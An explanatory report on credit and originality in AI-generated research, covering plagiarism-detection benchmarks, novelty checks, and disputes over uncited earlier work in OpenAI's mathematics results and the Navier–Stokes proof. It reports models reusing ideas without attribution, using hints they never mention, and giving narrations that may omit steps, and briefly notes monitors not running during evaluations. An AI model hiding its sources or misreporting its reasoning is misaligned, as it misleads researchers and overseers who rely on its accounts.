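- the same models with access to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers
- OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from the scientific literature
- Turnitin, the commercial text-matching service

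According to the reviewers' summaries, none of these was accurate enough. The models did well only when the researchers gave them the source paper, so the main difficulty was finding it.

### What the detectors of 2026 achieve

PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, tested this search step in 2026. The organisers used four language models to write new papers, each merging two to four real ones (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*). Contestants had to find the sources of 200 such papers among 100,000 articles.

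Plain word matching did surprisingly well. The standard method, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Its first ten results contained 57.7% of the true sources, compared with 44.5% for a strong embedding model. Greiner-Petter and colleagues explain that physics and computer science papers are full of specific terms that remain after heavy paraphrasing. The winning team combined word matching with embeddings and used each sentence of the suspicious paper as a separate query. It found 85.4% of the sources in the first ten results and 96.3% in the first hundred.

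These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the organisers had selected papers with recoverable traces of their sources. In a second test without that selection, GPT-OSS merged three papers at a time. The best entry found 79.7% of the sources in its first ten results, though the winning team didn't take part in this test.

The competition also shows how partial detection can misplace credit. The models merged the papers one after another, so the last source left the strongest traces. Most teams' systems often found the last source but missed the first two. An editor who relied on such a system would credit one researcher and overlook two others.

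In one case, no system found any source. The generated paper was about digital health tools, while two of its sources were about image recognition and turning stories into video. The sources were in the model's prompt, but it apparently made up the paper without using them.

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well novelty checks judge the candidate papers that a search has found. The researchers took 95 recent machine-learning papers and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 disguise each as a new proposal in four ways, from a change of voice to a complete restructuring with a different theoretical starting point. At most 2% of the six-word sequences in a disguised version could also occur in the original. Each novelty check received the proposal and up to 20 papers, including the original. The researchers repeated the test with the original removed, in which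 case a good check should let the proposal pass.

They also measured false alarms on 400 AI-written ideas. No earlier paper in the pool seemed to contain these ideas, and human researchers later published them in part.

| Novelty check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the source removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword overlap (ARC) | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
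| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| Filter from the 2024 idea study | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| OpenNovelty-style check | 379 | 38 | 11.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Several checks caught the copies only because they rejected nearly everything. The clearest example is the filter from the 2024 study, which rejected 359 of the 380 proposals even when the source was absent. CoI-Agent and the researchers' own ClaimNov did much better, and the difference between them is within statistical error.

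ClaimNov splits a proposal into a few claims and finds the most similar claims in earlier papers. A model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete), and a stronger model receives all the ratings before giving a verdict. When Liu and colleagues applied a stricter rule, rejecting any proposal with a central claim that an earlier paper covered, they caught all 380 copies, but false alarms rose to 56.8%.

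Another of their experiments matters more for credit. They worked one existing paper's contribution into each of 100 apparently new ideas. ClaimNov correctly judged 91 of them new overall, but ranked the borrowed paper first for only 25. Simple word matching over the whole proposal ranked it first for 74. So a tool that judges novelty well can still fail to identify the work a proposal should cite.

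Both tests are easier than the task Gupta and Pruthi gave their experts. The PAN systems only had to find the sources, and Liu and colleagues' checks only had to pick out a source from 20 papers. Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the disguised texts and served as the judge, which may have helped it. All the copied texts came from models that were given the source. A model that reuses an idea from its training may keep fewer of the technical terms that made word matching work.

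### How far to trust the 24%

The sample of 50 documents is small and was not drawn at random. Even if it had been, sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 14% to 37%. Gupta had looked at ten of the published examples before the main study, gave six of them a 4 or 5, and later included the adjusted scores in the total. At most six of the 12 confirmed cases can therefore come from those ten, so the other 40 documents contain between six and 12, a rate of 15% to 30%. Confirmed cases remain when the exploratory ones are excluded, but the rate could be well below 24%.

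The study had no human control group, and one of its reviewers objected to this. In response, Gupta and Pruthi used a substitute: they had a language model extract complaints of copying from old peer reviews of 990 human-written papers at four conferences. The rate of complaints ranged from 0.8% at ACL 2017 to 6.3% at ICLR 2017 and was about 3% overall.

This baseline is almost certainly too low, because the old reviewers were doing ordinary peer review, and Gupta and Pruthi's main argument is that experts overlook copied ideas unless they search for them. A fair comparison would mix human proposals with AI-written ones and give the same experts the same instructions. The AI Scientist's developers have argued that many of the uncited overlaps are omissions that human authors also commonly make, and there isn't enough data to refute this. Papers can also be published despite overlap. Liu and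 colleagues collected 160 papers in which an ICLR reviewer had said that some contribution already existed, and the conference had accepted 62 of them.

There is little evidence on how far experts agree, because only one expert scored each of the 36 new proposals. The only second opinions came from the source authors, who lowered the score by one point in 33.3% of cases and by two or more in 22.2%. A two-point cut always takes a document below the threshold, so in more than a fifth of these cases the source's author didn't see significant borrowing. Because the scores changed so often, one reviewer thought each proposal needed two or three independent raters.

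Gupta and Pruthi draw the opposite conclusion. They call 24% a lower bound because more experts would have recognised more sources. Both points have merit, since a lone expert can easily miss a source and one who presumes plagiarism can overrate a resemblance. Consulting the source authors corrects only the second error, and they may have their own reasons to see their work in someone else's. The figure is best read as evidence that such borrowing was common in the output of these agents, most of which came from one design, not as a rate for AI research in general.

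*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports expert novelty ratings of 4.00 out of 5 for AI and climate research and 3.20 for chemistry and biotechnology. These ratings don't show that later agents copy less, because they came from only six experts and the study included no similarity checks. Gupta and Pruthi's earlier study also started from high novelty ratings.

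### Whether a one-to-one match proves copying

A one-to-one match shows that the idea wasn't new, but not how the model arrived at it. The agent may have retrieved the paper during the run, or the model may have learned the method in training. It may also have combined the same older ideas that the human authors combined. Before Lin and colleagues' paper, researchers already sampled several answers and grouped those with the same meaning, and more than one person could have thought of replacing the groups with a weighted graph.

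Liu and colleagues' data show that such coincidences happen. They had Sonnet 4.6 write 3,000 proposals from the abstracts of 30 machine-learning papers. In 407 proposals, a second model found at least one contribution that also appeared in papers from after March 2026, and none that appeared in the nearest earlier papers. Sonnet's training data end in January 2026, so it couldn't have learned from the later papers, and their authors had presumably never seen the proposals. Both were building on the same earlier work. A single shared contribution is a weaker match than a whole method in five steps, so these results don't show that the resonance proposal was also a coincidence. But they do mean that overlap alone can't establish whether an idea was copied.

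The agent that wrote the 36 new proposals searches for papers as it works, so its log would show whether it retrieved the source, but not whether the model learned the method in training. If the agent did retrieve the source, someone could repeat the experiment of deleting Dana's reply, but remove the paper from the search results instead.

A researcher who learns of Lin and colleagues' paper should cite it even if the model reinvented the method. Whether the model copied or reinvented the method matters for the accusation of plagiarism and for any claim about what the model can do by itself.

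### Mossel's argument about automated plagiarism

Mossel turns this uncertainty into a general argument against claims that language models reason. His paper *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* dates from January 2026, and he revised it in June. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's output is evidence of reasoning only if its training data contain no near-duplicate. If they do, the model has reproduced someone's work, and without attribution that is plagiarism.
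2. Outsiders can't search the data of the major commercial models. Even if they could, the earlier version might be in other words or another language.
3. They can't repeat the experiment either, because companies keep updating their models and rarely publish full transcripts or failed attempts.
4. By the philosopher Karl Popper's principle, a claim is scientific only if some test could prove it false.
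5. Claims that a model reasoned its way to a discovery therefore don't yet count as scientific.

He wants anyone who makes such a claim to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself and the complete transcript.

Mossel has a second argument for his charge of automated plagiarism. Researchers have extracted verbatim training text from language models, and he expects models to reproduce ideas in the same way. Since many users assume that a fluent answer is new, he expects uncredited ideas in much of the recent literature. The same tools also make deliberate theft easy. He imagines an agent that combines the latest papers from a conference into a new submission, which is close to what the PAN organisers built.

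The second and third premises are strong. The fourth is a respectable standard, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it as neatly as Mossel suggests. Popper's principle requires only that a false claim can be exposed. Closed training data make it impossible to confirm that a model never saw a solution, but anyone can still refute a claim of discovery by finding an earlier paper with the same result, as happened repeatedly with the Erdős problems.

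The evidence for automated plagiarism is weaker. Extracting verbatim text shows that models memorise wording, but Mossel only expects that the same is true of ideas. Gupta and Pruthi's study is better evidence, though it covers only 50 documents. Two of the overrated discoveries Mossel cites, by DeepMind's AlphaTensor and GNoME, do little to support his case because neither system is a language model. Closed data also make his own charge hard to test. He accepts this, writing that nobody can currently decide between the reasoning and plagiarism accounts, yet he still concludes that people's trust in model reasoning licenses plagiarism.

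Since Mossel revised the paper, models have proved new theorems, some of which settle questions that specialists had worked on for decades. These results are strong evidence against any claim that models *only* retrieve. A proof of a minor lemma might go unnoticed in an old thesis, but a complete solution to a famous open problem would have attracted attention when it appeared, so it is very unlikely that the training data contained one that every specialist had missed. Mossel doesn't say that models never reason, and his first premise allows for a result with no near-duplicate. But for such theorems, the question he treats as undecidable can be settled reasonably well without access to the training data.

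A new theorem can rest on someone else's method, as with Erdős Problem 728. A model can derive such a theorem but fail to credit the method it learned, as a careless human author might. Mossel's choice between reasoning and plagiarism excludes this combination.

The theorems are also little evidence of whether AI-written research proposals are original. A wrong or incomplete proof fails when someone checks it, so a model that only rephrases old arguments will make little progress on an open problem. Proposals have no equivalent check, so a reworded version of an existing method may pass if it reads well and sounds new. The same model could therefore produce original mathematics and unoriginal proposals.

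Mossel's most practical remedy is for researchers to check whether an answer, or something close to it, already exists before they present it as their own. Northwestern University (2026) reports on a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that also puts the responsibility on the researcher. Checking used to take an expert an hour or more per proposal, with no guarantee of finding the source. The PAN results suggest that software can now do much of the searching, at least when the proposal keeps the source's technical terms, and give the expert a list of possible sources to read.

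## Mathematical results from AI and disputes over uncited papers

Even original proofs from AI can omit credit for earlier ideas. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on well-known open problems, each with a computer-checked proof. Two days later Steve Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, complained that one of them used an idea from a 2016 paper of his without citing it. He didn't dispute the proof, and he wrote that the result deeply impressed him.

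### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, credits the results to an internal version of Astra, which the company launched in September as GPT-6 Astra. The tokens used to find the ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices of Sol, an existing OpenAI model. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote in a post, included in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that the company also tried other major problems without success.

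A 249-page manuscript with the same title, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, sets out the proofs like ordinary research papers, with reference lists. Each result also has a *Lean certificate*, the proof rewritten in a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI also published what it called the model's narration of its thinking process, in a document headed "How the ideas came together".

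According to the announcement, the model produced the mathematical arguments, people at OpenAI used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then wrote the Lean versions with some human help. OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. It also wrote that attribution should honestly reflect how a result came about, so it would be wrong to claim human authorship for a proof that an AI system generated entirely.

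That principle divides the credit between the model and OpenAI's staff, but it doesn't cover earlier mathematicians. The same announcement said that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a highly critical blog post, points out that these two statements are hard to reconcile.

The release did credit some other people's work. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that the code repository names two earlier Lean projects on sphere packing and records that OpenAI contacted their authors. The chapter on Connes's rigidity conjecture mentions a concurrent counterexample by Shuoxing Zhou, who had worked partly with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean certificates don't help with credit, and someone still has to confirm that each Lean statement matches the original problem.

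### The Mellin transform in both papers

Miller's complaint concerns sphere packing, the question of what fraction of a space equal balls can fill without overlapping. Since 1978 the best general upper limit on that fraction in *d* dimensions had been roughly 2^(−0.599*d*). OpenAI's model lowered it to roughly 2^(−0.604*d*). In 1,000 dimensions, this change in the exponent alone makes the limit about 40 times tighter.

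The proof uses a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. The method requires an auxiliary function *f* that depends only on the distance from a central point. Beyond some radius, *f* must never be positive. Its Fourier transform, which describes *f* as a mixture of waves, must never be negative, and the two functions must have the same value at the centre. Any such function gives a limit on the density, and a smaller radius gives a tighter limit.

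The difficulty is that the conditions apply to *f* and its Fourier transform at once, and changing one changes the other everywhere. The Mellin transform makes the connection easier to handle. It turns *f*(*r*) into a function of a complex number *z*, by integrating *f*(*r*) · *r*^(*z*−1) over all distances *r*. If M is the Mellin transform of *f*, and M̂ is the Mellin transform of the Fourier transform of *f*, then

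M̂(*z*) = π^(*d*/2 − *z*) · Γ(*z*/2) / Γ((*d* − *z*)/2) · M(*d* − *z*),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to other numbers. Taking the Fourier transform now only means replacing *z* with *d* − *z* and multiplying by a known factor.

In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) writes that OpenAI presented the use of the Mellin transform on Cohn–Elkies functions as its first new idea. But this use had already appeared in Section 5 of Cohn and Miller (2016), *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing*. The formula above appears in both texts and differs only in its letters, such as *n* and *s* for *d* and *z*.

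However, neither text presents the formula as new. Cohn and Miller call it a short calculation and refer to a textbook by Lieb and Loss, while OpenAI's chapter cites a 1971 textbook by Stein and Weiss and a standard online reference work. Their overlap beyond the textbook material is the decision to apply the formula to Cohn–Elkies functions.

They then use the formula differently. While studying the best possible functions in dimensions 8 and 24, Cohn and Miller noticed numerically that certain coefficients seemed to be simple fractions. They used the formula to restate this as a pattern in the values of the Mellin transform. In dimension 8, for example, they conjectured that one value is exactly 1/15. The passage is about a page long.

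OpenAI's chapter is about what happens as the number of dimensions grows without limit. It uses the formula to show that the radius can't fall much below √*d*/π, then alters the Mellin transform of a bell curve to build functions that come arbitrarily close to that radius. The 2016 paper contains none of these estimates.

Howlett's Scientific American article, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, goes too far in claiming that the proof hinges on an argument that first appeared in Cohn and Miller's paper. The proof does depend on the formula throughout, but the formula is much older than 2016, and the hard estimates built on it are new. In a more measured post, Miller compares OpenAI to an academic who claims a stunning result while plagiarising "less-critical details".

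The manuscript also doesn't present the transform as an innovation. Miller was probably reading the narration, which he discusses just before giving his page numbers. He places the Mellin transform near the top of page 2, but it first appears on page 3 of the manuscript. He also objects that Cohn's work should have come up earlier, but the manuscript discusses it from the first paragraph of the introduction. The narration therefore seems to have given less credit than the paper it explained.

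### How easily OpenAI could have found the paper

The sphere-packing chapter lists 24 references. Cohn is an author of eight, two of them with Miller, but their 2016 paper is missing. One of the listed papers, *Universal optimality of the E8 and Leech lattices and interpolation formulas* (2019), cites it. *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing* (2016), a survey of the field, has a passage on "the Cohn-Miller paper". When Miller searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", his paper with Cohn came up first. An hour later, OpenAI's posting ranked above it.

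flyingpenguin maintains that OpenAI's paper does cite Cohn and Miller once, for a preliminary step. The sphere-packing chapter published on 1 August doesn't, so the blog may be describing a later revision or another chapter, or it may be wrong.

### Whether the similarity shows copying

Miller writes that the 2016 paper "was surely used in training its models" and asks what else could explain the similarity. He is very probably right about the training, since the paper had been freely available for ten years and several other papers in the field discuss it. But the model may instead have learned the formula from the textbooks that the chapter cites, or from other work on Fourier analysis. It may also have worked out independently that the formula would help.

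The match is close, but how much that proves depends on how rare the shared idea is. Suppose that, before anyone compares the texts, there is an even chance that the model drew on the 2016 paper, and that the match is certain to appear if it did. If the match would appear half the time even without the paper, finding it raises the chance that the model drew on the paper from 50% to only 67%. If the match would appear without the paper just once in a hundred times, the chance rises to 99%.

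The Mellin step looks more like the common kind of match. OpenAI's chapter uses the Mellin transform because the Fourier transform of such a function involves only the product of two distances, and the Mellin transform simplifies integrals of that form. A specialist could think of this without having read Cohn and Miller. Anyone who applies the transform correctly gets the same formula, so the identical equations add little evidence beyond the fact that both texts use the transform.

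The 2016 paper also contains a rule whose reuse would have been much better evidence of borrowing, but OpenAI's proof has no such rule. To build their functions, Cohn and Miller choose in advance the points where each function has to be zero. They leave the first two thirds of these points in place and push the rest outward, moving the last one by 25% in squared distance. They call the fractions 2/3 and 1/4 "somewhat arbitrary", so a model that arrived at the same rule with the same fractions would almost certainly have got it from their paper.

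The mathematician Levent Alpöge gave the same ten problems to a different model, Anthropic's Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access. As thezvi reports, it solved five of them within 24 hours, not including sphere packing. Alpöge thought both models had found essentially the same argument for only one of the five, Ehrhart's volume conjecture. So two models can produce the same proof without either seeing the other's, though the agreement could still come from a common source, since both had presumably trained on much of the same mathematics.

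The comparison makes it plausible that the 2016 paper influenced the model, but falls well short of showing that the proof depended on that paper.

The missing citation is a fault whether the model took the idea from the 2016 paper or rediscovered it, because readers needed to know that Cohn and Miller had published it first. Mathematicians routinely cite earlier work they find only after finishing a proof, as OpenAI did with Zhou's. One sentence saying that Cohn and Miller had already used the Mellin transform on these functions in dimensions 8 and 24 would have been enough. The people who prepared the manuscript could have found the paper with one search, so they can't blame the model for the omission.

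Miller told Howlett that OpenAI was running over other people's work "in a deliberate way" and that this pointed to research misconduct. In his post three days earlier, he had considered whether OpenAI was careless with citations or its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it couldn't find the right ones, and he wrote that he would like to believe the latter. Comparing the texts supports his complaint about credit but provides no evidence that anyone left the paper out on purpose. Under the US federal rule on research misconduct, a finding would require at least recklessness.

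### Non-sofic groups and the decade without progress

The dispute over another of the ten results was mainly about the announcement. A *group* is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is *sofic* if shufflings of finite sets can approximate it to any accuracy. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI's model constructed one that isn't.

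Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Howlett that the result stunned him until he read it as he would a human's paper. He and some colleagues then found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. According to flyingpenguin, the first is by Gábor Kun and the second by Kun and Andreas Thom, though Howlett names Thom as a co-author of both. Thom, however, praised the new proof in a summary on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, calling it "creative and at the same time elementary".

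Combining two published ideas to settle an old question is a substantial achievement, and much human mathematics works the same way. The manuscript also seems to have credited the ideas properly. Even flyingpenguin, a critic of OpenAI, says it cites both papers. Fournier-Facio said that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas correctly, and he blamed a "big PR machine" that wanted the results to sound as impressive as possible.

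He had a good case against the announcement because, as he argued, the 2016 and 2019 papers show that work on the problem had not stalled. OpenAI could reply that neither paper settled the main question. That defence works better for sphere packing, where the exponent hadn't changed since 1978. But even there, OpenAI cites refinements from 2024 in its manuscript and says that its theorem confirms a growth rate that Cohn and four colleagues conjectured in 2020. Few readers who were told there had been "no progress" would guess that specialists had already predicted the answer.

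A third result, on *quantum parallel repetition*, shows the same problem. Two players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once, and the question is how quickly their chance of winning every copy falls as the number of copies grows. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that it falls at a polynomial rate and left open whether it falls exponentially. OpenAI's model has now proved that it does. In posts that thezvi quotes, Yuen writes that he was gratified to see the proof start where his paper left off. His result was about ten years old, so the claim of a decade without progress is barely accurate.

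OpenAI had overstated the novelty of its mathematics before. In October 2025 its vice president for science, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Olson (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had found existing answers online and that Weil deleted the post. The mistake in August was smaller, since the ten theorems were new and only the account of earlier work was misleading.

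### What OpenAI changed

By 6 August OpenAI had replaced the claim about a decade without progress with a statement that each result "resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem". flyingpenguin complains that the page kept its original date and did not mention the correction. According to the same post, a spokesperson said that the company meets the standards expected of human mathematicians.

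Miller found no contact address for the work and tried to reach OpenAI in other ways. On 16 August he added to his post that he had still received no response.

In September, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations led to a separate dispute over unpublished work, which Axios covered in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Before releasing several hundred more results on 6 October, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, according to its post *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It put the papers in a public repository with procedures for revisions and citations, and promised better citations in future releases. These procedures could deal with complaints like Miller's, but the post doesn't mention him or the 2016 paper.

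### Elliptic curves found by Claude

A complaint from October 2026 about Anthropic's model Claude involves a different kind of evidence. An *elliptic curve* is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Number theorists look for curves with special properties, such as an unusually large number of independent solutions in fractions. Elkies, the co-inventor of the sphere-packing method, and Zev Klagsbrun have set records in this search.

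On 15 October a Mathstodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), posted a remark from a video by the number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo. Lozano-Robledo called it unfortunate that someone had to "reverse engineer the examples found by Claude" to reveal that they exploited work by Elkies and by Elkies and Klagsbrun. The post doesn't identify the curves, the person who traced them or the method, and it includes no reply from Anthropic. The complaint is serious, but this second-hand report has too little detail to judge whether Anthropic failed to give credit.

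Specialists often find record curves by designing a family of curves that all have many solutions, then searching the family for members with even more. Each member comes from one value of a parameter. Rewriting a curve's equation can hide where it came from, but doesn't change a number called the *j-invariant*. To attempt a reconstruction, a specialist could calculate this number for one of Claude's curves and check whether any member of a published family has the same one. If so, a further calculation would show whether the two curves are the same.

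A match of this kind would be much stronger evidence than the Mellin formula. Everyone who applies the Mellin transform gets the same equation, but a curve chosen without knowledge of the family would be very unlikely to belong to it. Elkies and Klagsbrun would deserve a citation even if Claude had come up with the same family independently.

### What a narrated account of reasoning can prove

The full trajectory would be the best evidence of where Astra got the Mellin step. If the model had web access, the trajectory would show whether it opened the 2016 paper. The announcement doesn't say whether the model had web access or how it produced its narration, which may omit steps the model took.

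Mathematicians have found these accounts useful but incomplete. Miller calls OpenAI's narration "scientifically crucial" because it explains the key steps of the discovery. Yuen found the part on quantum games "interesting but opaque". It jumped from the problem to the decisive construction without making clear why anyone would try it. A reader looking for sources would most want an explanation of that jump. The narration would read the same whether the model had recalled a paper at that point or tried many ideas that failed.

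OpenAI's October release has the same limitation. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems, only ten of which come with the prompts and an account of the model's attempts. They object that OpenAI "spuriously" calls these accounts reasoning traces when they are compressed summaries. OpenAI's post does call them summaries.

An original trace can be much more informative, as *Polylogarithmic Approximation for Packing Convex Polyhedra* (2026) shows. The researchers had an algorithm for packing solid shapes, but their analysis of it didn't work, so they asked ChatGPT 5.5 to repair the analysis. The model failed, but its reasoning traces showed that it was looking at a paper by Wang and Zahl, which alerted the researchers to a connection with the Kakeya problem, a well-known question in geometry. They might never have learned of the paper from the failed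 answer alone. They built their own proof on the connection, cited the paper and explained in a methods note how they had found it.

Someone should therefore read any source that appears in a trace or narration, and probably cite it. But a source may also have contributed without appearing there. In the planted-hint experiments, models used hints that they never mentioned in their final answers, and a narration written for readers is more like a final answer than a raw trace. The omission of the 2016 paper from OpenAI's narration does little to weaken Miller's suspicion, though a mention would have supported it.

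### What the Leiden Declaration asks for

OpenAI's announcement expressed respect for the signers of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which a group of mathematicians and other scholars had published on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorses it, and more than 4,400 people have signed. Attribution is one of its main concerns, and it warns that models trained on published work often fail to cite what they combine and that press releases tend to undervalue the human work behind a result. *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, a press text from IMA, quotes one of the drafters, Rodrigo Ochigame, who saw "inadequate attribution of related ideas" in OpenAI's May disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture.

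The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the AI tools they use. Because these tools are known to attribute ideas poorly, it also asks authors to actively look for and credit the sources that made a result possible. If they can't attribute the result satisfactorily, they should say so in the publication. Human authors remain responsible for the proof and for complete and accurate citations. Companies that work with mathematicians should meet the same standards.

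By the declaration's standard, OpenAI accepted only part of the responsibility. It vouched for the correctness of the proofs, which the Lean checker had largely established, but not for the citations, which no checker had examined. Under the declaration's rule, the people who prepared the manuscript had to look for earlier uses of the Mellin step, whether the model had copied it or rediscovered it.

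OpenAI's position on credit for the model also differs from the declaration's. The declaration says that credit belongs to people and should not go to automated systems, whereas OpenAI considers it dishonest to put human names on a model-generated proof. The difference is narrower than it sounds, because the declaration also requires authors to disclose how they used AI. A paper can state that a model produced the argument, name the people who take responsibility for it and cite the earlier work. Most of OpenAI's manuscript comes close to this, but it needed one more reference for sphere packing.

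## The Navier–Stokes dispute: unpublished work, rumour and training data

Miller's 2016 paper was on the open web, so anyone could compare it with OpenAI's proof. In September 2026 a harder dispute began over unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had tried OpenAI's August problems on Claude, had spent about a year on the equations of fluid motion. They had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI then solved the most famous problem in the area within a week, using a model it was still training, and Buckmaster asked whether their Codex sessions had contributed.

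### The two accounts

Buckmaster gave his side in a four-page statement. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts from those days, quotes its main passages. OpenAI gave its side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The two accounts agree on the order of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their main results | Buckmaster |
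| 22 August | The proof-checking language Lean confirms their first proof | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems and sets its agents to work | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | The agents reach a proof, about 88 hours after the first of them started | OpenAI |
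| 6 September | OpenAI finishes its Lean check and holds two calls with Buckmaster | Both |
| 7 September, just before midnight in New York | The pair publish | Buckmaster |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes | OpenAI |

OpenAI's agents worked in groups, each given a different version of the problem. They could run code and read a stored copy of the web. After one group solved an easier problem, OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It later used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once.

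### What each side proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂**u**/∂t + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇p + ν∇²**u** + **f**,  ∇ · **u** = 0,

where **u** is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and **f** is any outside force. The prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can *blow up*, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

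The official description accepts any of four answers, A to D. Under A and B, flows with no outside force always stay smooth. Under C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, some flow breaks down. OpenAI proved C, which covers infinite space, and D, which covers space that repeats periodically.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked mainly on the Euler equations, which set ν to zero. They proved that an Euler flow with a smooth outside force can blow up, and did the same for two related systems. They also had a proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but Lean had not finished checking it. OpenAI's agents had found an Euler blowup with no outside force. This is in one respect stronger than the pair's result, because zero counts as a smooth force.

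These problems are hard because the force must be smooth. Anyone can choose a flow that speeds up without limit, put it into the equation and calculate the force it would need. Normally that force also grows without limit. A solution needs a flow for which the other terms in the equation become huge but cancel so closely that the remaining force stays smooth.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had already come close. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they combine infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a cascade that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the force they needed was rough. Both AI-assisted teams found ways to make it smooth.

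OpenAI's announcement says that the proofs "differ significantly". At a press briefing, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, said that its Euler proof used entirely different means from the pair's. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that he also said the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to theirs. These statements are compatible, since two proofs can share a method and differ in almost every detail.

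Alpöge's first impression was that OpenAI's proof was closer to a different Euler proof that he and Buckmaster hadn't released. If that impression is right, the unreleased proof is the most important one to compare with OpenAI's.

### Access to the pair's sessions

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. The agents had a stored copy of the web, but they can't have read the pair's papers there, because the papers went online two days after the agents finished.

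No public evidence contradicts this denial, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for it. Brown also wrote that the company's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations. TNW mentions that no monitoring system caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki. If OpenAI's storage system records who opens each session, an outside auditor could check fairly quickly whether any person or agent opened the pair's sessions during the run.

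### Training on the pair's data

A model can learn from a conversation in training without anyone looking it up, so a denial of access doesn't rule out training on it. Buckmaster says he asked on the call whether the model had access to the Codex sessions or had trained on them, and was told that it didn't look up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer.

Andreas Thom, whose earlier work with Gábor Kun the August result on non-sofic groups builds on, had a similar experience. Notebookcheck reports that he and a colleague in Dresden had spent months developing related ideas in ChatGPT. After the August announcement, he asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them. OpenAI researcher Mark Sellke replied in one line that this did not happen. Thom argues that the reply addressed only direct access, and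 in hindsight he calls it dishonest.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company may train on content from its services for individuals, including Codex, unless the user opts out. It doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, according to Axios. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* says it is unclear which kind of account Buckmaster had. According to *your data never left your computer* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the company uses user feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, as every such company does.

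On 8 September OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. De-identification protects users' privacy by removing names and other personal details, but a new lemma can remain in the data without its author's name, which makes the author harder to credit.

The next evening OpenAI gave the New York Times a much firmer statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. The company "categorically" ruled out that what Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months" had affected its system, through training or otherwise.

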